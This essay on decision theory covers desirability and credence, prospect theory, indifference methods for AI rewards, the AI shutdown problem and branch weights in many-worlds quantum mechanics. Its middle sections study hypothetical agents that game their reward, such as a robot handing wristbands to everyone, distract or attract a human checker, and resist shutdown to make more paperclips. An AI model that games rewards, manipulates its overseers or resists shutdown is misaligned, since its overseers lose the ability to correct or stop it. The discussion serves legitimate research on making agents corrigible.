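### Whether desirability should depend on credence

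The philosopher David Lewis relied on the opposite principle, that learning a proposition is true does not change how desirable it is. His critics call this principle Invariance. He used it in 1988 to argue against the claim that a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it would be good.

If this claim is true, and learning that a bridge will be built does not change how much a resident desires it, then learning this must not change her credence that the bridge would be good either. Her credences that the bridge will be built and that it would be good must therefore be independent. Lewis pointed out that ordinary learning can destroy that independence.

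Say the resident has credence 1/2 that the town will build the bridge and credence 1/2 that building it would be good. She treats the two as independent, so she has credence 1/4 in each of the four combinations. She then learns that at least one of the two propositions is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves her with credence 1/3 in each of the other three. Her credence that the bridge would be good is now 2/3, but her credence that it would be good if the town builds it is still 1/2. Learning that the town will build it would therefore lower both her credence that it would be good and her desire for it, and Invariance forbids the drop in desire.

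Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reply that Invariance is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis was using. In Jeffrey's theory, as an agent becomes more confident that a proposition is true, its desirability approaches that of the tautology. The desirability of a pass, for instance, fell from 5 to 0 as the student became certain of it. Lewis's argument fails without Invariance.

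Lewis accepted Invariance because he thought that a completely specific possibility would include all the facts about what is good, so an agent could value it without consulting her own opinions about goodness. He said that if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to suffer forever, he would have to call that good, though he gave the possibility almost no credence. According to Stefánsson and Bradley, this view requires propositions about their own goodness. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that such propositions exist. Stefánsson and Bradley describe a framework, developed by Bradley and Christian List, that avoids these propositions by keeping factual and evaluative claims separate.

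Stefánsson and Bradley argue that when something becomes more likely, only the numbers that measure how good it is change. An agent can keep the same ranking of possible worlds from worst to best while the zero point moves. This is their reply to the objection that how good something is should not depend on how likely it is, since the end of a famine, for example, is surely no less good because we expect it.

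Schwarz agrees that the zero point can move, but doesn't think this refutes Invariance. Invariance holds if we keep the original scale, since learning that a proposition is true then leaves its desirability unchanged, but it fails if we reset the tautology to 0. He compares arguing over which scale is correct to arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Each scale suits a different question. Suppose two independent benefits are worth $5 each, and someone already has one of them. She would pay $5 for the other, measured from where she is now. Once she had both, her happiness with her situation would correspond to $10, because both benefits count.

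Schwarz is right that the choice of scale doesn't affect whether an event with probability one has the same desirability as the tautology. The choice matters more to Lewis's argument, because the claim Lewis was attacking equates a desirability with a credence. Credences have a fixed zero, so someone who makes that claim can't move the zero point of the desirability scale without considering credences.

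Stefánsson and Bradley reject the simple version of the claim for a different reason. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about saving Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, but our credence that it would be good cannot be twice as high, because credence cannot exceed 1. The strength of a desire must therefore depend on how good the outcome would be, as well as on how confident we are that it would be good.

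### Theories that bend probabilities

The theory described so far weights each outcome in proportion to the agent's credence in it, but people often don't choose this way. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported how 95 people chose between hypothetical options. Given an 80% chance of winning 4,000 Israeli pounds or 3,000 for sure, 80% chose the sure 3,000. But 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000.

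The second problem is the first with both probabilities divided by four. In expected utility theory, this divides both expected utilities by four and leaves their order the same, as long as winning nothing is equally bad in both problems. Someone who prefers the sure 3,000 should therefore also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000.

Ruggeri (2020) led a replication of the 1979 study with 4,098 participants in 19 countries. Participants no longer clearly favoured either the 20% or the 25% chance, splitting 51% to 49%. However, the contrast between the two problems replicated in every country, as did the study's other tests of the effect of certainty. Most effects were smaller than in the original study.

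Ruggeri's team also found that prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed to explain their results, could account for 91% of the choices compared, while expected utility theory could account for about 44%. Prospect theory had an advantage because any choices that fit expected utility theory also fit some version of prospect theory.

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe a value curve that flattens as gains or losses get larger and is steeper for losses. The theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight, which may be higher or lower than the probability. Suppose probabilities of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.2 have weights of 0.6, 0.29 and 0.26, and treat the value of money as equal to its amount. The 80% chance of 4,000 is then worth 0.6 × 4,000 = 2,400, which is less than the sure 3,000. In the other problem, the 20%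 chance of 4,000 is worth 0.26 × 4,000 = 1,040, which is more than the 25% chance of 3,000, worth 0.29 × 3,000 = 870.

Prospect theory changes the weights of probabilities between 0 and 1, but a probability of 0 still has a weight of 0 and a probability of 1 a weight of 1. Certainty is especially attractive in the example because the sure 3,000 has a weight of 1, while a probability of 0.8 has a weight below 0.8.

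Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, applies the weights to improvements. It starts with an option's worst possible result, which counts in full because the agent is certain to get at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility has the same structure, but she offers it as an account of how rational people may choose, whereas prospect theory describes actual choices.

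Suppose a cautious agent weights a possible improvement by the square of its probability. She is certain that E will occur, and that a coin toss will then give her 4 on heads or 10 on tails. She values this at 4 + 0.25 × (10 − 4) = 5.5, while the ordinary average is 7. Heads therefore has a weight of 0.75 and tails 0.25. Her caution moves weight from the better result to the worse one, but both results are part of E, so E's total weight is still 1. If she were certain to get 10, the improvement from 4 to 10 would have a weight of 1² = 1, and she would value the outcome at 10.

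In the original prospect theory, the weights of an event and its opposite could add up to less than 1, but a single sure outcome still had a weight of 1. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version uses rank-dependent weights, which add up to 1 for any option that offers only gains or only losses.

The same choices can also be explained without distorting probabilities. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) extends Jeffrey's theory to agents who care about what could have happened. Someone who gambles on the 80% chance and wins nothing knows that she could have had 3,000 for sure. If this makes winning nothing as bad as losing 2,000, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 2,000 = 2,800, and she should take the 3,000. In the other problem neither option was safe, so she may have less to regret. Without any regret, the chance of the larger prize is worth 800 and the chance of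 the smaller one 750. On this explanation, she gives an 80% chance its full weight of 0.8, and prefers the sure 3,000 because she would regret turning it down if she won nothing.

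## Acting as if an event could not happen

When money she would have if E happened became worthless to Beth, she bet as if E could never happen, although she still thought it as likely as not. This makes it hard for an observer to infer her beliefs from her bets, but someone designing an artificial agent can use the same effect to make the agent ignore an event without giving it a false belief.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, say that an agent has effective disbelief in an event if it behaves as if the event could never happen, whatever it believes. The agents they study maximise a reward, a number that the designers assign to each complete history of the agent's observations and actions. Reward therefore serves as utility. An agent's policy is its plan for what to do after every possible sequence of observations.

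### The same reward whatever the agent does

Suppose an agent has the reward R, and its designers want it to ignore an event Z. They change the reward so that the agent gets a constant, c, if Z occurs and R otherwise. Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 13 shows that the agent will then act like one that maximises R and thinks Z is impossible.

The theorem assumes that Z is unriggable, meaning that at every stage Z has the same probability, p, whichever policy the agent follows. For each policy, S is the sum of the reward R over all histories in which Z does not occur, with each history's reward multiplied by its probability under that policy.

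An agent that thinks Z impossible discards every history in which Z occurs. The probabilities of the remaining histories add up to 1 − p, so it divides them by 1 − p to make them add up to 1. It therefore values the policy at

V(disbelieving) = S / (1 − p)

The indifferent agent keeps all the histories. Those in which Z occurs have a total probability of p and are all worth c, so it values the policy at

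V(indifferent) = p × c + S = p × c + (1 − p) × V(disbelieving)

Neither p nor c depends on the policy, so the second agent's value for each policy is the first agent's value multiplied by a fixed positive number, plus a fixed amount. Both agents therefore rank the policies in the same order.

For example, an agent can accept or refuse a bet that loses 99 if a fair coin lands heads and wins 1 if it lands tails. The agent's designers have fixed its reward at 0 if the coin lands heads.

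| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| By the original reward | 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × 1 = −49 | 0 |
| If the agent thought heads impossible | 1 | 0 |
| With the reward fixed at 0 on heads | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |

The agent accepts the bet knowing that the coin is fair, although the bet is worth −49 by the original reward. A constant other than 0 would add the same amount to both entries in the last row.

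Designers could make this change to a reward too complicated for them to understand. Armstrong and O'Rourke also expect the indifference to last even if the agent becomes much more capable than the people controlling it.

### The wristband robot

The main example is a robot that works at the door of a concert and later at the bar. Half the guests are adults, and each guest has a 2/3 chance of looking the age they are. At the door, the robot can give a guest an over-18 wristband, withhold it, or ask for an identity card. One time in a hundred, a human then checks the guest's card and corrects the wristband if it is wrong.

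The robot loses 1 if the human has to correct it, and 1 if it asks a guest for a card itself. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. Its designers hope it will give wristbands to the guests who look like adults, which would earn it an average of 149/300, or about 0.5 per guest. But the robot gives everyone a wristband, because it can then sell a drink to nearly every guest and earn an average of 0.99.

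To prevent this, the designers make the reward count only if the human checks the guest's card. Otherwise the robot gets 0 whatever it does. Z is now the event that the human does not check. It has a probability of 99%, but the robot acts as if the human checked everyone.

If the human checked everyone, no child would keep a wristband and every adult would end up with one. Handing out extra wristbands would not increase the robot's sales, so it would only have to avoid penalties. Its expected rewards, given a check, are as follows.

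| | Guest looks adult | Guest looks under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 |
| Withhold it | 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| Ask for a card | 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 | 1/3 − 1 = −2/3 |

The first number in each sum is the chance of a sale to an adult, and the second is the expected penalty. The robot gives wristbands only to the guests who look like adults. Because a check is so rare, the robot's actual expected rewards are a hundredth of those in the table, but this does not change which action is best.

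A robot that really believed every guest would be checked would act like the indifferent robot at the door and at the bar, but it would falsely conclude that every guest who had kept a wristband was an adult. The indifferent robot uses the true probabilities. When a guest looks like an adult and has kept a wristband, and the robot has received no penalty, its credence that the guest is an adult is 200/299, or about 67%. It serves the drink anyway, because its reward does not depend on what happens to unchecked guests.

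### Influence and certainty

The robot has no influence over which guests the human checks, but suppose it could attract the human's attention or distract him. When the human checks a guest, the robot earns 1/3 if the guest looks adult and 0 otherwise, an average of 1/6. If c, its reward when there is no check, is 0, the robot has a reason to attract attention when an adult-looking guest arrives. If the designers set c at 1, it does better by distracting the human from every guest.

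A robot that thought an unchecked guest impossible would have no such reason to interfere. The indifferent robot doesn't care what it does with unchecked guests, but it may still care how many there are. If c were set at 1/6, the robot would have no preference about whether a check took place until it saw the guest. It would then want a check if the guest looked adult and no check if the guest looked young. No single value of c removes the incentive to interfere in both cases.

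The equivalence also fails if Z is certain. Then 1 − p is 0, and the disbelieving agent's formula divides by zero because the agent has discarded every history. The indifferent agent's formula is still defined, but it gives every policy the value c. As the previous section showed, a certain event can be null only for an agent with no preferences among acts.

If one guest in a million were checked instead of one in a hundred, the robot would behave exactly the same. If it learned that the human had gone home, it would have no preference between giving a child a wristband and refusing one to a pensioner. Armstrong and O'Rourke's model avoids this because the robot can never learn that a guest has gone unchecked.

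### Compensation for being switched off

In 2010 Armstrong proposed a method called utility indifference. An obvious use for such methods was to keep an agent from resisting being switched off. In 2015 Nate Soares, Armstrong and two colleagues described a broader aim in *Corrigibility*. Thorstad (2026) lists their conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

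Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing its round and 0 if someone switches it off first. If there is an even chance of being switched off, preventing it is worth 5 to the robot. A constant reward for being switched off would have the same fault as the constant in the wristband case. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead describe a reward that adjusts to the situation. When the change happens, the agent receives what it could have expected to earn by carrying on, minus what it now expects to earn.

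The delivery robot would then receive 10 for being switched off halfway through its round. Since it gets 10 either way, it would give up nothing to prevent the shutdown or to bring it about.

But the robot would also plan as if nobody would ever switch it off. Suppose one route is worth 10 if the robot finishes it, but a shutdown would leave parcels in the street. Another route is worth 9 and keeps the parcels safe throughout. The compensation keeps the values at 10 and 9 however likely a shutdown is, so the robot takes the first route even if a shutdown is 99% likely.

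The agent would also have no reason to use any resources to repair a broken off switch, although Soares and colleagues wanted it to do so. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that it would not even have a reason to preserve the compensation, because deleting the compensation would not change the agent's expected reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) credits Soares and colleagues with showing how hard it is to define a utility function that meets all their demands.

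### Neutrality about length of operation

More recently, Thornley (2025) drops the attempt to make the two outcomes equally good. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* proposes agents that have preferences only between courses of action in which they run for the same amount of time before someone shuts them down. Such an agent can prefer making five paperclips in one day to making four in one day, but it has no preference between making four in one day and making a thousand in two days.

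An agent can lack a preference between two outcomes without finding them equally good. If it finds them exactly equally good, any improvement to one makes that one better than the other. But someone who can't rank a holiday in the mountains against one by the sea may still be unable to rank them when the mountain hotel offers a free breakfast. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. A gap can remain when what the agent stands to gain changes, whereas compensation has to match the gain exactly.

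In practice, an agent can rarely choose how long it will run. It can only make some lengths more likely than others. Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between lengths will not give anything up to do this. He compares the agent to a customer who wins a free ice cream, with a wheel deciding the flavour. If she has no preference between the flavours, she won't pay the shopkeeper a dollar to bias the wheel.

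Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and can either allow a shutdown or resist it. Resisting loses the agent one paperclip but probably lets it run longer.

| | Paperclips if it stops after step 1 | Paperclips if it stops after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

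An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist the shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options one length at a time. Allowing the shutdown gives it one more paperclip at either length, so it allows the shutdown.

Unlike the delivery robot, this agent takes the possibility of an early shutdown into account. It still gives weight to what it would achieve in a short run, so it can have reasons to leave its work in good order. It disregards only its own influence on how long it runs.

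Comparing options at one run length at a time does not always settle the choice. For example, an agent managing a bank account might be able to earn $1 now or invest and earn $3 later, and investing is better only if the agent is still running by then. For such cases, Thornley derives a further rule, under which the agent adds up the utility it would get at each possible length and ignores how probable the lengths are. Designers can set how much a gain at one length counts against a gain at another by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable gambles, a method Thornley adapts from Ramsey.

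If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. This is sensible in Thornley's example, where the agent has a 99% chance of running long enough to collect. But it would also invest if that chance were 1% and the expected return only 3 cents. *Corrigibility Transformation* warns that treating a very small chance of persisting through a shutdown command as a certainty can harm an agent's performance and fail to make it corrigible.

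Thornley also discusses cases in which his agents might resist shutdown. In one, an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its off switch because that happens to be the most convenient place. He thinks several switches would deal with such accidents.

The case is harder if the agent would treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If it were still running at the second step, it might expect to make 10 paperclips there after resisting, rather than 2. Resisting is then better when the run is long, and comparing the lengths one at a time no longer rules it out. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a feeble attempt. In his example, a feeble attempt raises its chance of reaching the second step only from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also thinks such evidence will matter less as the agent gets a better estimate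 of its power.

### Whether neutrality is worth its cost

Comparing outcomes one length at a time can look like a well-known mistake. Thornley considers an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect her parked car. Whether she comes back to a smashed windscreen or an intact one, she would rather have kept the $10. She should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thorstad compares neutral agents to a man who refuses to pay his taxes because he would be better off with the money whether or not he went to jail.

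Thornley answers that the driver prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. Thornley's agent has no corresponding preference for two paperclips in a long run over one in a short run, so it doesn't give up anything it prefers.

This is a good defence of the agent's consistency, but people who want paperclips may still be disappointed. If a long run gave the agent 100 paperclips in the second step instead of 2, it would still allow the shutdown, even though allowing it would yield 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 101 = 11 paperclips on average and resisting would yield 0.9 × 100 = 90.

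Thorstad finds the same drawback in experiments with simple trained agents. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward for training agents to be neutral. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues used it to train agents that collected coins on a grid. They scored each agent on how evenly it chose between possible run lengths, and on how many coins it collected compared with the most it could have collected in the same time. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

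Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on both measures and still collect few coins. In his example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Standard agents often learn to press it so they can collect both coins on the grid. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do so even if the extra moves let it collect a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their second measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

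Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training. Thorstad thinks that an agent that cared about human preferences would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and might then want to stop. Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if designers fail to give an agent the right goals, as with the agent that cares only about paperclips. Thorstad replies that failing to give an agent exactly the right goals is very different from making one so unconcerned with people that it would ignore their warnings and cause a catastrophe.

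### Belief for theory and belief for practice

People also leave real possibilities out of their decisions, though they are usually not indifferent to them. In *Outright Belief* (2012), the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood describes choosing between a bus and a train from London to Oxford. He considers that the bus may take an hour and a half in light traffic or at least two hours in heavy traffic. He does not consider that it may crash, although his evidence makes clear that it could.

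Wedgwood explains this by proposing that each person has two sets of credences. Theoretical credences reflect how well the evidence supports a claim, while practical credences guide decisions. The traveller has a theoretical credence slightly below 1 that the bus will not crash, but his practical credence is 1 when he chooses how to travel.

Wedgwood argues that people need both. To calculate an expected value, an agent must treat some list of possibilities as complete, but nobody can list everything that might happen to a bus. This argument assumes that Jeffrey's decision theory is false, because that theory does not require such a list.

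Practical credences can change with the decision. Wedgwood normally treats it as certain that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. If someone offered him a bet that paid $1 if he was right and had him tortured to death if he was wrong, he would stop treating it as certain and refuse the bet. He thinks theoretical credences must guide this change, since someone with only the practical credence of 1 could see no risk in the bet.

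He proposes that practical credences should minimise the expected penalty for being wrong, calculated from the theoretical credences. The penalty grows with the distance between a credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and the practical situation determines how fast it grows. Suppose a person has a theoretical credence of 0.9. If the penalty is the square of the distance, her practical credence should also be 0.9. If the penalty is the cube, her practical credence should be a more cautious 0.75. If it is the distance to the power of 1.1, her practical credence should be about 0.9999999997.

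Wedgwood suggests that most practical situations call for a penalty of this last kind, with a power between 1 and 2. However, such a penalty never raises a practical credence to 1 unless the theoretical credence is already 1. If the penalty were the distance itself, the practical credence would be 1 whenever the theoretical credence was above 0.5.

On Wedgwood's account, a rational person never has a practical credence of 1 in something if her theoretical credence in it is 0.5 or less. A lawyer may treat a client as innocent when defending him while being almost sure that he is guilty. Wedgwood does not count this as belief but calls it "acceptance", a term he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The wristband robot is more like the lawyer than the traveller, since it acts as if a human will check every guest while giving each check a probability of 1%.

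The traveller still cares what happens to him in a crash, and would start to consider the possibility of one if he heard that the bus had faulty brakes. The agent that bets on the coin would accept the bet even if it stood to lose 99 million on heads, because its reward on heads would still be 0.

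## Branching worlds, where every outcome is certain and weights still differ

The cook was certain that the tenth guest would eat the soup, but she could give his taste a weight of only 0.1 because nine other people would eat it too. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everyone faces a similar problem about their own future. Every possible result of a measurement occurs, and a different later version of the person who made the measurement sees each result. The person making the measurement has to decide how much each later version of herself counts.

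### How a world branches

A physicist who measures an electron's spin along a given direction always finds it either up or down. Before the measurement, the electron may be in a superposition, a state that combines up and down and gives each a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. If the squares are 0.2 for up and 0.8 for down, a physicist who measures many such electrons will find about a fifth of them up.

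On the traditional account, the measurement also makes the superposition collapse, leaving only one result. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping the collapse. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, explains the consequences using Schrödinger's cat, which is in a superposition of alive and dead. Someone who looks at a living cat sees a living cat, and someone who looks at a dead cat sees a dead one. The equations then imply that someone who looks at the cat in the superposition ends up in a superposition of seeing a living cat and seeing a dead one.

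The superposition soon spreads to everything around her, and its two parts stop affecting each other, a process called decoherence. Each part then looks like an ordinary world containing one cat. These parts are called branches. A branch's weight is its squared amplitude, and the weights add up to 1.

Wallace acknowledges that this picture is controversial. He defends it by arguing that no known alternative reproduces more than a fraction of quantum mechanics' successful predictions.

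Suppose an agent accepts the branching picture and knows the electron's state. She has credence 1 that some branch will contain the result "up" and credence 1 that some branch will contain "down". The Born rule still assigns 0.2 to "up", but it is unclear what this could be a probability of, since she knows everything that is going to happen. If there is one branch for each result, it is also unclear why the number should be 0.2 rather than 0.5.

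The agent still has to make decisions, even though every result of a measurement occurs. Greaves points out that thinking her choice is pointless confuses those results with her options. If she bets on the electron, both results occur, and the bet is in force in both branches. The branches she would have had without the bet do not come about.

### The olives and the chocolate

In Greaves's example, an agent who hates olives can sign a form before someone measures an electron's spin. If she signs, her successor in the spin-up branch will be force-fed olives and her successor in the spin-down branch will get chocolate. If she does not sign, neither gets anything. Greaves assumes only that the three outcomes are equally spaced in utility. Suppose the utilities are −1 for olives, 0 for nothing and 1 for chocolate, and the branch weights are 0.2 for spin-up and 0.8 for spin-down.

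| | Spin-up successor | Spin-down successor | Value if she cares by branch weight | Value if she cares equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −1 | 1 | 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0 |
| Do not sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she cares about her successors in proportion to their branch weights, she should sign. If she cares about them equally, she has no preference.

Greaves calls the numbers that multiply the utilities a caring measure. They represent how much the agent cares about each successor compared with the other. They cannot be the agent's credences that the results will occur, because both credences are 1.

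Greaves takes her reason for caring about both successors from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He argued that what matters in survival is having later people connected to us in the right way, by memory, character and causation. People normally have one such successor at a time, so they have never had to divide their concern. Someone about to branch has several, and the reason for caring about one applies equally to the others.

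This does not tell her how to weigh one successor's olives against another's chocolate. Greaves argues that decision theory can help, because it already deals with agents who balance what they would get in different situations. An agent ordinarily considers every situation because she does not know which will be real, while the Everettian does so because all of them will be real and she cares about the person in each.

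An agent who believed in collapse would do the same calculation, but 0.2 would be her credence that the result will be up. If she signed, she would think that probably nobody would have to eat olives, whereas the Everettian who signs is certain that somebody will. We cannot tell from a signature which belief the signer holds, just as we could not tell from the soup whether the cook expected her tenth guest.

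The low-weight successor is just as real as the other. Greaves says being real is all or nothing, and the olives taste as bad in a branch of weight 0.2 as in any other. She is willing to say there is less of the spin-up successor, or that more of the agent's future lies in the other branch, but her account doesn't depend on either description.

The difference between the two beliefs could show up in preferences about several branches at once. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005), an unpublished paper that Wallace warns he may no longer endorse, discusses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. Someone would rather be a physicist than a musician, but would most like to be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others. This violates dominance, the principle that an option gets better if one successor gains and none loses. No caring measure over the two careers can represent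 the preference, because an average of a better career and a worse one is always below the better one.

Wallace doesn't share the preference, and notes that something similar happens without branching. A man with one square of chocolate might prefer giving it to one friend over another, but prefer tossing a coin to either. He cares about fairness as well as about who gets the chocolate, and his preference is consistent with dominance once the description of the outcomes includes fairness. Wallace admits this reply doesn't cover every case, but thinks the remaining ones are contrived.

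The caring measure also avoids the result that a certain event cannot be null for an agent who has preferences. Even if the agent gave the spin-up branch no weight, she would still prefer signing because of the chocolate. The olives and the chocolate are both certain, but each is only part of her future. Her whole future has a weight of 1, the sum of 0.2 and 0.8.

### Whether she should feel uncertain

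Some philosophers think the agent should feel uncertain about the result even though she knows all the facts about the measurement. If this attitude, known as subjective uncertainty, is correct, 0.2 can be an ordinary credence.

In 1998 the philosopher Simon Saunders argued by elimination that a person can be uncertain what she will see even when every outcome is sure to occur. Suppose Alice is about to measure an electron's spin and will have two successors, each seeing a different result. She could expect nothing, as if she were about to die, but having two successors is hardly the same as dying. She could expect to become both, but they will not share a mind, and we have no idea what it would be to anticipate seeing two incompatible results at once. The remaining possibility is that she expects to become one of them and does not know which.

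Greaves and Saunders agree that someone is a later stage of Alice if the right causal and structural relations connect them, and that no further fact makes one successor the real Alice. Greaves concludes that Alice should be certain she will see up and certain she will see down, because one such successor will see up and another will see down. This does not mean she should expect a single experience of both.

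A defender of subjective uncertainty could say that Alice can be certain only of what all her successors will see. Each will see a definite result, but the results will differ, so there is no fact about which one Alice will see. That may leave room for uncertainty. Greaves replies that people can be uncertain only when there is a fact they do not know. An electron often has no exact location, and a physicist who understands this is not uncertain about where it is, because she knows the question is a bad one. Alice should likewise drop the question of which result she will see and ask what each of her successors will see, which she already knows.

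Defining uncertainty as giving some weight to each result when making decisions does not help either. Alice would then count as uncertain, but the original worry was that decision theory does not apply to people who are certain. Answering that worry requires a notion of uncertainty that does not come from decision theory.

If Alice's successors keep their eyes closed after the measurement, each will know that both branches exist but not which one she is in. Some argue that Alice should therefore choose now as her successors would choose before they look, since they will have learned nothing relevant in the meantime. Greaves accepts this argument but thinks it obscures the real reason for signing the form, which is that the agent cares more about the successor who gets the chocolate, not that both successors will briefly be unsure where they are.

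Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, tries to keep probability without making Alice ignorant of which successor she will become. He compares the measurement to dealing four aces to four players. The ace of spades is certain to be dealt, but each player has a probability of 1/4 of receiving it. In the same way, he says, someone is certain to record up, but the probability that Alice's future self will record up is 0.2. This number comes from the Born rule, which he adds to the theory as a postulate, as collapse theories do.

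Baxter admits that the card players are separate people before the deal, whereas a single Alice continues into both branches. He finds this so awkward to describe in ordinary English that he coins the pronoun "we-I" for a speaker with several futures. The difference matters if Greaves is right about uncertainty. A player doesn't know before the deal which card she will get, but Alice already knows before the measurement what each of her successors will record, and there is no further fact about which of them will be her. Baxter's postulate may give her a probability, but she still has nothing to be uncertain about.

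In 2008 Saunders and Wallace tried to show that Alice can be uncertain in much the way a card player is. They proposed that two people exist before the measurement and share everything until then, as two bus routes can share a road before it forks. Each can then wonder which one she is. In 2026 Wallace wrote that whether worlds split or overlap is controversial, and suggested that these may be two descriptions of the same reality. If so, whether Alice counts as uncertain may depend on how we describe her. The branch weights are the same on both descriptions, so she can weight the olives by 0.2 either way.

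### The argument from decision theory

None of this explains why an agent should care about her successors in proportion to their branch weights. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that rationality requires her to, and Wallace later developed the argument. The claim is ambitious because Savage's theory allows two rational people with the same evidence to have very different credences, while Deutsch's argument would leave an Everettian no choice about her caring measure.

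The argument begins with two branches of equal weight. In Wallace's simplified version, an agent chooses between a bet that pays $1,000 if an atom decays and one that pays $1,000 if it does not. Immediately after the payment, a process erases every trace of what the atom did and which bet she chose. Whichever bet she chose, she now has $1,000 in one branch and nothing in another of equal weight. Since both bets lead to the same future, she has no reason to prefer one, and must care equally about the two branches. Wallace adds that the conclusion holds without the erasure, because her successors do not care about the traces.

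This kind of symmetry is harder to use if there is only one world. The atom then decays or does not, and either way the two bets have different results.

The next step extends the result to unequal weights. Suppose a laboratory measures the electron by linking it to a second system that can give five readings, each with a weight of 0.2. The first reading occurs with up and the other four with down. By the previous step, the agent must care equally about the five branches, so 1/5 of her concern goes to up and 4/5 to down. The same method works for other fractions, and Deutsch and Wallace extend it to weights that can't be written as fractions.

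The laboratory could also measure the electron directly, producing one branch of weight 0.2 and another of weight 0.8. Deriving the Born rule for this case too requires assuming that the agent doesn't care how a measurement is made, as long as the quantity measured, the state and the payoffs are the same. Wallace calls this assumption measurement neutrality.

Greaves shows that someone who cares equally about every branch has a reason to reject it, even though it sounds harmless, since few people care how a measuring device works as long as it works. The choice about the olives illustrates that reason.

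| How the laboratory measures the spin | Spin-up branches | Spin-down branches | Value of signing if she cares equally about every branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0 |
| With the second system | 1 | 4 | 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 |

This agent accepts the argument when the laboratory uses the second system, but sees no reason to apply the same numbers to a direct measurement. In an Everettian world, a measurement is a physical process, and these two processes appear to leave her with different numbers of successors. Calling her irrational for caring about this difference assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

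Recent work has not settled how much the argument assumes. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) describes a version by Wallace that follows Savage and adds axioms to ensure that the agent has enough acts to choose from. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) argues that Deutsch's original proof contains two unstated assumptions. One is probabilistic, and the other is non-contextuality, which roughly means that a result counts the same whatever else the measurement could have shown. Greaves, however, holds that Deutsch's tacit assumptions are not directly probabilistic.

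The argument for the Born rule may also be circular. Decoherence makes the interference between branches very small. Ignoring what remains because its amplitude is tiny seems to presuppose that small amplitudes matter little, which is part of what the argument is meant to establish. *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse* (2023) extends existing justifications of the rule to a more general kind of quantum state but explicitly sets this problem aside.

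### Whether branches can be counted

An agent who cares equally about every branch, on the ground that all are equally real, can get conflicting weights for the same outcome when branches split again. Suppose the world branches on a coin toss, and then only the heads branch splits on a second toss. After the first toss, one of two branches has heads on that toss, so heads gets 1/2 of the agent's concern. After the second, two of three branches do, so it gets 2/3. If she is offered a bet on the first toss that pays out after the second, equal concern gives her both 1/2 and 2/3 as the weight for heads.

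Branch weights do not have this problem, because when a branch splits, the new weights add up to the old one. If each result of the first toss has a weight of 1/2 and the second toss divides the heads branch equally, the three branches have weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the two in which the first toss landed heads still total 1/2.

Khawaja (2026), in *Conquering Mount Everett*, proposes a counting rule that avoids the conflict. Under his rule, an agent should set her credence that she is in a particular kind of branch by counting the branches that exist when she observes the result. If she looks after the first toss, she should have had credence 1/2 in heads. If she keeps her eyes closed until after the second, her credence should be 2/3. The answer depends on when she looks, but each observation gets only one answer.

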